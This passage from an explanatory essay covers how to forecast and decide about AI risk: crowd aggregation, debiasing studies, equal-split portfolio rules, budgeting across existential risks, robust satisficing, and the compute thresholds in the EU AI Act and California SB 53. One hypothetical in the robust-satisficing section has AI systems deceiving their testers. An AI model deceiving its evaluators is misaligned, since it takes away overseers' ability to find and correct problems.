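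Averaging several people's forecasts has a similar effect. In Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues' *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduced bias and drew more information from the crowd.

The Good Judgment Project went beyond simple averaging. It combined people's odds and then raised the result to a power a:

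Combined odds = (geometric mean of individual odds)ᵃ

If three forecasters say 60%, 70% and 80%, their odds have a geometric mean of about 2.4 to 1, or 71%. Raising those odds to the power a, with a = 2, gives a combined forecast of 85%. This adjustment can help because each forecaster may have different evidence, so the group may have reason to be surer than any one member. The adjustment would make forecasts worse if they had all read the same articles. The project had hundreds of resolved questions from which to estimate a. There are no resolved questions about AI catastrophe, and the result depends heavily on the value chosen. A panel's estimate of 3% becomes 0.1% if a is 2 and 15% if a is ½.

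Feedback also helps, within limits. In one study that Yudkowsky describes, people gave ranges they were supposed to be 98% sure contained the truth, so only 2% should have missed it, but 34% did. After the researchers scored their answers and explained calibration at length, the miss rate fell to 19% on new questions.

In a 2015 study, Carey Morewedge and colleagues had participants play a computer game or watch a video about several common biases. The game also gave them personal feedback. It reduced biased answers by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later, while the video reduced them by about 19% both times. These results show that the effect of a single lesson can last. But the researchers mostly used test problems rather than forecasts, so the results don't show that the lesson makes someone better at predicting AI.

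Paying people to be accurate is a less reliable way to correct bias. Schwarz and colleagues cite a large review that found no replicated case of higher stakes making people follow a theory of rational choice they had violated at low stakes. Holding people accountable for their decisions helps in some cases and does harm in others. People who don't know a better method just put more effort into the wrong one.

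### Remedies for biases about AI

Davies and Roy-Stang look for a remedy for each of about twenty biases that could affect judgments about AI. The table sorts some of their suggestions by the evidence they give that people's answers improved.

| Remedy | Bias it is for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a record of the reasons for a forecast | Hindsight bias | Reduced the bias in a laboratory |
| Reward correct answers | Conjunction fallacy | Error rate fell from 58% to 33% |
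| Discuss the problem with two other people | Conjunction fallacy | Error rate fell to 17% |
| Show probabilities as graphs | Neglect of base rates | Better probability judgments |
| List reasons why a number someone has just mentioned is irrelevant | Anchoring, or staying too close to that number | Reduced the bias in an experiment |
| Remind people to consider whether information is true | Believing repeated claims | Better judgments of accuracy |
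| Tell people about anchoring | Anchoring | Ineffective |
| Warn people about following the crowd | Following the crowd | No effect on financial choices |
| Hide other people's ratings until everyone has judged | Following the crowd | Untested; they say it needs a test |
| Teach people about rare disasters that past data don't show | Ignoring extreme risks | Related learning experiment only |
| Make decisions with no other work on the screen | Influence of irrelevant information | No test of this remedy |

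They found no remedy for framing, in which people respond differently to the same facts when they are worded differently, or for overestimating one's own self-control. They also note that one possible approach to self-control assumes willpower runs out during the day, an idea based on findings that other researchers have had trouble replicating.

The successful tests mostly used puzzles or laboratory tasks with known answers. None involved estimating a risk from AI, and Davies and Roy-Stang call for experiments in organisations that make decisions about AI risk. Until someone runs them, the first six remedies are reasonable to try because they take little effort and have worked elsewhere. Keeping a record also lets people check later whether the other remedies worked.

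Some of their suggestions could backfire. They recommend considering the opposite to counter several biases, but don't say how many reasons to ask for, and they advise teams to generate long lists of options and risks before choosing. They also advise policymakers to imagine a range of unprecedented futures, but Tetlock's open-minded experts became less accurate after considering many detailed scenarios. The Good Judgment Project's training also told forecasters to imagine possible futures, yet it improved their accuracy overall, possibly because it taught them to start from base rates as well. Nobody has tested that part of the training separately.

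### Sharper estimates or just different ones?

A debiasing scheme for AI forecasts should improve discrimination, the ability to tell what will happen from what won't. Lowering every forecast by 15 percentage points doesn't improve discrimination, but it can still seem to work in a year when few of the forecast events happen.

Suppose an organisation tests two training schemes on a set of yes-or-no questions about AI. One teaches people to discount hype, which lowers all their forecasts. The other teaches them to look up past results for similar questions. For simplicity, assume that everyone in a group shares one forecast for all the events that happen and another for all those that don't.

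| Group | Forecast for events that happen | Forecast for events that don't | Gap | Brier score if half happen | Brier score if a quarter happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Discount hype | 45% | 25% | 20 points | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Look up past results | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Discounting hype backfires in the busy year, when many of the events happen, and helps in the quiet one, when few do, although people are equally good at telling which events will happen in both years. Looking up past results helps in both. A test therefore needs random assignment, enough questions, and a fair number of events that happened and events that didn't. Researchers should report how well people distinguish the two separately from the Brier score, because the Brier score can improve just because forecasts shifted in a direction that happened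 to suit that year.

Shifting every forecast in the same direction is sometimes right. If a group's forecasts on hundreds of resolved questions have been 15 points too high, it should lower its forecasts on similar new questions. But it should measure the error again when conditions change. A correction fitted to years when forecasters underestimated AI's progress would overshoot if progress slowed.

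Nobody can measure either the gap or the bias in estimates of catastrophe. The public's estimate of the chance of extinction fell 600,000-fold after people saw a list of unlikely events, but we can't tell from that whether the new answers were any better. We also can't tell whether a course improved people's judgment just because it left everyone more worried.

Researchers could instead test how well people judge arguments. They could collect sound arguments for and against a high risk, plant a factual or logical error in half of each kind, and ask trained and untrained people to rate them all. If the training works, trained people should separate sound arguments from flawed ones more sharply than untrained people do, on both sides. If they just rate every alarming argument lower, or every reassuring one, they have learned which conclusion to prefer.

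## Which simple rules lead to good decisions about AI risk?

A better estimate of AI risk helps someone choose a policy only if it could change the choice. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on a programme that would remove a tenth of the chance of an AI catastrophe, and it would pay up to $10 trillion to avoid that catastrophe. The programme is worth its cost if

Chance of catastrophe × 1/10 × $10 trillion > $1 billion

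The programme is worth funding if the chance of extinction from AI is above 0.1%. The superforecasters' median estimate was 0.38% and the experts' was 3%, so the minister can fund it without knowing which group is right. If the programme cost $20 billion, the threshold would be 2%, and the disagreement would matter a great deal because 2% lies between the two estimates.

So a rule for choosing can work well even if it forecasts badly. It may not need a forecast at all.

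### Dividing money equally

Around the fourth century, Rabbi Isaac bar Aha advised people to keep a third of their wealth in land, a third in merchandise and a third on hand. Economists call this the 1/N rule, which means dividing money equally among N options. The main alternative is Harry Markowitz's 1952 method, which calculates the best mix of investments from their average returns, how much each return varies, and how the returns move together.

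*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) tested 14 methods of this kind on seven sets of investment data. None was consistently better than 1/N. The paper's main measure was the Sharpe ratio, an investment's average return above the safe interest rate divided by the standard deviation of that return.

The trouble is that the calculation needs estimates, and small errors in them can have huge effects. An earlier draft, *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), gives an extreme example. Two investments each return 8% a year on average, vary equally, and have a correlation of 0.99. The best mix is half of each. But suppose the investor wrongly estimates the first one's return at 9%. If m₁ and m₂ are the estimated returns and r is the correlation, the calculated share for the first investment is

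(m₁ − r × m₂) / ((1 − r) × (m₁ + m₂)) = (9 − 0.99 × 8) / (0.01 × 17) = 6.35

An investor with $100 would therefore put $635 into the first investment and raise the extra $535 by borrowing units of the second and selling them. Someone who divided the money equally would have chosen correctly without estimating anything.

More data would reduce such errors, but the basic version of Markowitz's method would need more than 3,000 months (250 years) of it to beat 1/N for a portfolio of 25 investments, according to the draft's calculations. Investors typically use five or ten years. The method is more likely to beat 1/N when there are few investments, a long record, and a best mix that is much better than an equal one.

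Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the tests with data up to 2023. More methods beat 1/N than before, but still none did so on every set of data and every measure. Here are the monthly Sharpe ratios for two of the data sets:

| Investments | Equal shares | Best mix, with hindsight | Best mix, estimated from the past ten years |
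|---|---|---|---|
| Ten American industries and the whole market | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| 24 American portfolios, most of them grouped by company size and value | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

In the first row, estimation error outweighed the benefit of calculating the mix. In the second, the calculated mix had more than twice the Sharpe ratio of equal shares, but it did worse on another measure that penalises variation differently.

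*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) attributes the poor results to the short records used to estimate returns, which often produce implausible expectations. It found that optimized portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones when the estimates used longer records. This fits DeMiguel and colleagues' explanation. They had offered 1/N as a benchmark that any more sophisticated method should beat, and had never recommended it as a strategy.

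A foundation with ten promising AI safety projects and no record of similar ones is in a worse position than these investors, so dividing its money equally among the projects might be a sensible start. But the split depends on how the foundation lists its options. If it divides its money equally among AI, pandemics and nuclear war, AI gets a third. If it lists AI takeover and AI misuse separately, AI gets half, even though the dangers are the same.

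### When the aim is to survive every danger

Investment returns add up, so a good year for one share can make up for a bad year for another. But surviving a pandemic doesn't make up for dying in a nuclear war. If the dangers are independent, the chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each.

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out the best way to divide a budget in this situation. Each risk has a baseline chance of survival, s. It also has an addressability, a, which is how much that chance would rise if the risk received the whole budget. They assume that half the money buys half the improvement. If v is the share of the budget that a risk receives, then

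Chance of surviving everything = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × …

The best division depends on s/a, which they call complacency. With two risks and a budget of 1, we can rewrite the product as

a₁ × a₂ × (s₁/a₁ + v₁) × (s₂/a₂ + v₂)

However the money is divided, the two brackets add up to the same total, and two numbers with a fixed total have the largest product when they are equal. The money should therefore go to the risk with the lower s/a until the brackets are level, or until the money runs out. That gives

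Best share for risk 1 = ½ + ½ × (s₂/a₂ − s₁/a₁)

with anything below 0 counting as 0 and anything above 1 counting as 1. The next table applies this to two pairs of risks.

| Pair | Risk | Baseline survival, s | Addressability, a | s/a | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar ratios | A | 4% | 5 points | 0.8 | 60% |
| Similar ratios | B | 40% | 40 points | 1.0 | 40% |
| Different ratios | C | 50% | 40 points | 1.25 | 100% |
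| Different ratios | D | 95% | 4 points | 23.75 | 0% |

If the same amount of money can raise the chance of surviving risk A from 4% to 9% or the chance of surviving risk B from 40% to 80%, risk A should get more money. The gain for B is eight times as large in percentage points, but spending on A more than doubles the overall chance of surviving both risks, while spending on B only doubles it.

Here is how some simple rules do on the two pairs:

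| Rule | Chance of surviving A and B | Chance of surviving C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Divide equally | 3.90% | 67.9% |
| Spend everything on the most addressable risk | 3.20% | 85.5% |
| Spend everything on the risk people are least likely to survive | 3.60% | 85.5% |
| Best division | 3.92% | 85.5% |

Dividing the budget equally is almost perfect for A and B but terrible for C and D, where it wastes half the budget on a risk that is already small and hard to reduce. The rules that spend everything on one risk give the best result for C and D but do worse than equal division for A and B.

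Equal division looks a little better when returns diminish. If the benefit grew with the square root of the money spent, half the budget would buy 71% of the improvement. Equal shares would then give a 76.6% chance of surviving C and D, still nine percentage points below the roughly 85.7% chance under the best division.

Ignorance is a better reason for equal shares, but only if it is nearly complete. Suppose a donor knows the numbers for C and D but not which danger is which. If she spends everything on one chosen by coin toss, the chance of survival is 67.5%, slightly lower than with equal shares. But if she is 55% sure which danger is C, spending everything on the one she thinks is C gives a 69.3% chance. Even weak evidence is worth using in this example, whereas the investors' weak evidence often misled them.

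### How people divided $100 million

Elga and colleagues then tested whether people's intuitions match the formula. They asked American adults to imagine running an organisation that reduces existential risks, and to divide $100 million among three independent dangers. Each person tried six of 120 problems. About 3,600 people took part, and the researchers kept the 2,072 who passed an attention check.

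People spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured evenness by entropy, which for three risks runs from 0, when one risk gets everything, to 1.10, when all three get the same. The best divisions in the first experiment had an average entropy of 0.83, compared with 1.03 for people's divisions. A split of 70%, 15% and 15% has an entropy of 0.82, and one of 50%, 30% and 20% has 1.03. Part of the gap may come from averaging, because the comparison seems to use the average answer to each problem. If one person puts everything on the first risk and another puts everything on the second, averaging their answers gives an even split between the two.

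People also gave too little to the risks they were least likely to survive. The researchers described people's choices with a simple rule that scores each risk on its addressability and its baseline survival separately, instead of dividing one by the other. The weights that best matched people's choices were 2.39 for addressability and 0.97 for survival, while the weights that came closest to the best allocations were 2.98 and 3.63. People gave addressability about 80% of the weight it should have had, and survival only about 27%. With the better weights, the rule's allocations had a correlation of 0.87 with the best ones, so people could have done much better without using a more complicated rule.

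Making the arithmetic easier did not improve people's choices. In one version, participants also saw the factor by which spending the whole budget on a danger would multiply the chance of surviving it. For risks C and D above, these factors would be 1.8 and 1.04. The factor equals 1 + a/s, so it ranks the risks in the same order as the formula. But 59% of participants failed the attention check, compared with 34% in a similar version without the factor. The extra number seems to have confused people more than it helped them.

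Elga and colleagues suggest a different remedy, which they have not tested. An adviser could show decision-makers a few complete budgets, each with its overall chance of survival, instead of describing each project separately. Hardly anyone would choose "half on each, 67.9%" after seeing it next to "all on C, 85.5%".

The participants were members of the public, and policymakers might do better. The real problem is also harder, since nobody can look up s (the chance of survival) and a for AI. But neglecting s matters less than the experiment suggests if the risk is as small as most forecasters think. The experts' estimate of 3% implies a 97% chance of survival and the superforecasters' implies 99.6%, which are so close that s/a depends almost entirely on a. Larger risks usually leave more to remove, however. If $100 million removed a hundredth of any risk, it would remove 0.03 percentage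 points from a 3% risk and only 0.001 from a 0.1% risk. For someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 50%, s also matters.

### Doing acceptably in most futures

When people can't agree on s, a or anything else, they can look for a policy that gives acceptable results under many assumptions. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) call this robust satisficing and examine it as part of Robust Decision Making, a method that Robert Lempert and his colleagues developed at RAND, an American research organisation.

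Their example is a study of climate policy by Robalino and Lempert, which compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology, and both together. The method works roughly like this:

1. Build a computer model of the situation and choose the policies to compare.
2. Run the model under many combinations of assumptions. This study used 1,611.
3. For each combination, measure each policy's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best one.
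4. Find the assumptions that determine whether a policy does well or badly.
5. Search for combinations that would overturn the result, and revise the policies if necessary.

The study found that the tax and subsidy together did better than the tax alone if severe damage from climate change was at least moderately likely, and so was an economy that departs from textbook assumptions about learning and the returns to large-scale production. The study didn't determine how likely each future was, but a government can use the result without agreeing on a precise forecast.

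The next table shows invented scores out of 10 for three AI policies under five views of the problem. A score of 5 or more counts as acceptable.

| View | No new law | Outside testing | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is easy to control and progress is slow | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| AI is easy to control and progress is fast | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| AI is hard to control, but tests catch the problems | 2 | 9 | 6 |
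| AI is hard to control, and tests miss some problems | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| AI is hard to control, and tests miss most problems | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Number of views on which the policy is best | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Number of views on which it is acceptable | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Someone using robust satisficing would choose outside testing, which is acceptable on four of the five views but best on only one. Someone who is sure that AI is easy to control would still prefer no new law. The rule is for people who aren't sure which view is right, or for a committee whose members are confident in different views.

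### Can anyone count futures without probabilities?

A serious objection from Mogensen and Thorstad is that saying a policy does acceptably in "most" futures requires deciding how much each future counts, which looks very much like giving it a probability. In the table, an analyst could split the last view into three, according to whether tests miss problems because AI systems deceive the testers, because the testers lack time, or because nobody knows what to test for. The pause would then be acceptable on five views out of seven and outside testing on only four. An analyst following the rule would now choose a pause, without having learned anything new about AI.

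Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial reply for cases in which the analyst counts sets of probabilities instead of futures. Some philosophers think that poor evidence supports only a range, such as 1% to 10%, and that no single number in the range is correct. If so, a weight on each number can't be the probability that it is correct. The reply fails for the table, as Mogensen and Thorstad more or less accept, because exactly one future will happen. It also fits poorly with how many supporters of these methods talk, since they often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there are true ones to be known.

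The other difficulty is explaining why anyone should settle for an acceptable policy instead of choosing the one that is best on the most views. Mogensen and Thorstad answer by comparing the views to voters. Choosing the policy that is best on the most views is like holding an election in which each person votes for only one candidate, so similar candidates can split the vote. Suppose that the pause comes in two versions, one year and two years, and each is best on one of the last two views. Having no new law then wins with two votes, against one for each of the other policies, only because support for a pause is split. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, so similar policies don't take votes from each other.

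This defence works only if "acceptable" has a fixed meaning. Lempert and his colleagues usually define it by regret: a policy is acceptable if it comes close enough to the best one available. Suppose that in the table, "close enough" means within four points. Outside testing still wins, because it is acceptable on four views and the pause on only three. If we then add a treaty that scores 10 on the fourth view and 0 on all the others, testing is no longer close enough to the best policy on that view. It is now acceptable on three views and ties with the pause, so adding the treaty has changed how the other two policies compare.

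Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed standard, especially for catastrophes. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe. A weakness of a fixed standard is that someone has to choose it. In the table, raising the standard from 5 to 6 makes testing and the pause tie.

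The counts are therefore the least trustworthy part of the method. Finding out where each policy fails is more useful, and it doesn't depend on how many rows the analyst draws. The table shows that outside testing fails if tests miss most problems. A government that chose outside testing would know to spend money on checking the tests, and might prepare a pause in case the tests turn out to be poor.

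### Heuristics for institutions

David Thorstad, the philosopher who gave the lowest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, argues in *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* that methods like this one are heuristics for organisations. Most heuristics researchers have found in companies are very specific. Cisco, for example, had a rule to buy only companies with at most 75 employees, of whom at least 75% were engineers, which a restaurant chain couldn't use. The methods for deep uncertainty are general, and Thorstad thinks they suit organisations but not individuals because organisations have the resources for computer models, decide in groups, learn their methods from experience, and often have a great deal at stake.

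His main example is a project to protect London from flooding by the Thames until 2100. Defences that are too low could let historic parts of the city flood, while defences that are too high would waste billions of pounds. Climate models can't reliably predict local sea levels that far ahead, so the planners supplemented the usual calculations with ideas from these newer methods. In one such method, info-gap decision theory, planners start from a best guess and work out how wrong it could be before a plan stopped being acceptable. Suppose their best guess is that the water will rise by one metre, and one wall would cope with a rise of 1.5 metres and another with 2.5. Planners using this method would prefer the second wall.

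Thorstad gives four reasons to call such methods heuristics. They use only some of the available information, and they derive only some of the conclusions which that information supports. Info-gap planners, for instance, don't work out how bad each failure would be. The methods also combine searching for options with choosing between them, and they include a lot of guidance on how to build the model.

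Thorstad uses this interpretation to answer two objections. The first is that organisations should simply maximise expected value. He replies that this may be the right standard for judging a decision without being the right way to reach one, because a full calculation can take a lot of resources and can overfit scarce data. The second is that the methods only restate old rules, such as choosing the option with the best worst case. He answers that the old rules cover only the final choice, while these methods also help people decide what to model and when to stop.

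The argument stretches the idea of a simple rule, since a method that needs a team of analysts and a thousand simulations is simple only compared with an even bigger calculation. Thorstad also sees some evidence that these methods work in the fact that organisations developed them for problems like their own. That evidence is fairly weak, because a method can spread when consultants sell it well. As he and Mogensen note in *Tough enough?*, nobody has observed the long-run results of decisions made this way. For AI, a government could at least compare the methods on shorter-term questions, such as which rules for reporting accidents still work three years later.

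### When nobody can foresee the consequences

Individuals can't run a thousand simulations before every choice, and their choices may affect the distant future too. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, consider someone deciding whether to get out of bed. Getting up early might make her more productive, and her work might influence a student who later governs a country. If most of what is at stake lies in the distant future, such effects could outweigh everything she can foresee. But she has no idea whether they are good or bad, and modelling them would take years she doesn't have before deciding.

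They reject three ways of dealing with unknown long-run effects. Gathering more evidence takes effort and has long-run effects that are just as unknown. Assuming that the unknown effects cancel out means assuming a remarkable coincidence, because a decision-maker can usually think of some reason why one choice might help more than the other. Ignoring very small probabilities requires a cut-off, and she can't tell whether the probabilities of these effects fall below it.

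Their solution is to ask how a person should make a decision instead of which option is best. These questions can have different answers. A man who buys the best available share because voices in his head told him to has made a good choice in a bad way. They suggest how much effort three decisions deserve:

| Decision | How to make it |
|---|---|
| Giving away $1 billion | Gather a lot of evidence and model long-run effects in detail |
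| Giving away $500 | Let a larger organisation decide, or compare a few options roughly |
| Getting out of bed | Decide quickly and consider only the near future |

Ignoring the long run saves effort, which matters most when little is at stake or the long-run effects are unpredictable. It may also improve the decision, because a model of the distant future needs many guesses, and each adds error. A simple curve can predict better than a flexible one for the same reason.

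The advice in the table is sensible, but Thorstad and Mogensen start from the intuition that it is right and then explain why it might be. They can't show that ignoring the long run leads to better results because, as they acknowledge, nobody can check a model of the distant future. The stronger argument is that ignoring the long run saves effort, and this applies well to AI. Someone deciding whether to use a chatbot for an email can reasonably ignore the effect on human extinction. A government has the money and staff to examine that effect, and its choice might matter, so it can't reasonably ignore the question when deciding whether to fund a large computing centre.

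### Thresholds in law

A law needs a rule that companies can apply without philosophical analysis or extensive simulation. The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, uses a rule with one cue, the amount of computation used in training. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act classes such models as posing "systemic risk", which brings extra duties.

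California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses two. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its heaviest duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, combines the same two cues. Here is how the European and Californian rules would treat four invented developers:

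| Training computation | Yearly revenue | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $5 billion | Systemic risk | All duties |
| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $50 million | Systemic risk | Some duties |
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $5 billion | Systemic risk | Not covered |
| 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $50 million | Below the threshold | Not covered |

California's rule for the heaviest duties requires both cues, whereas tallying lets one make up for the other. Fewer harmless developers face those duties as a result, but more of the dangerous ones escape them. Revenue is a better guide to who can afford to comply than to who might cause harm. A start-up with $10 billion from investors and no revenue could train one of the world's most capable models and still avoid the heaviest duties.

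The main advantage of counting computation is clarity, because a company can work out the number before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. Clarity matters more now that mistakes are expensive. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

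The disadvantage is that the cue becomes less valid as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, then

Computation needed after t years = 10²⁵ / 3ᵗ

After three years, a model could match abilities that once required 10²⁵ FLOP using about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1/27 of the threshold. At that rate, the computation needed falls tenfold in about two years and one month. California's higher threshold has the same problem. Training computation also excludes the computation a reasoning model uses while answering.

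Companies keep training larger models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the European threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and European governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

People who agree that the threshold is out of date can still disagree about which way to move it. If a certain ability is dangerous, such as helping someone make a pathogen, the threshold should fall as models need less computing power to gain that ability. If the danger comes mainly from the most advanced models, whose abilities nobody yet understands, the threshold should rise as newer models surpass them. The Act is closer to the second view. It requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary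 so that they "reflect the state of the art", and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons (text reproduced at ai-act-law.eu).

According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Article 51 of the Act also lets the Commission classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes the EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act, still provides criteria for models with systemic risk. The simple rule therefore handles the ordinary cases and officials can correct the rest, but correction is slow and depends on someone noticing that a small model is unusually capable.

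Legislators could keep the threshold mostly clear, and slow its loss of validity, by writing the updates into the law. If the law is meant to cover models above a fixed level of ability, the threshold could fall by a set factor each year. Companies could still calculate in advance whether a planned model would exceed it, but the law would cover more and more small developers. If the law is meant to cover the leading models, it could apply to the ten trained with the most computation. That rule would never go out of date, but a company wouldn't know whether it applied until its rivals had finished training.

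The accuracy the cue needs depends on what happens to the models it picks out. If passing the threshold only means that a company must test its model and report the results, a false alarm takes some staff time, and the tests soon show whether there was anything to worry about. Misses are more serious, because nobody tests a model below the threshold. A regulator could look for misses with little effort by testing a few of these models each year. If they were as capable as the models above the threshold, that would be a clear sign that the threshold should change. Computation would be a much worse cue for deciding which models companies may release, because a wrong answer would either ban a harmless product or approve a dangerous one.
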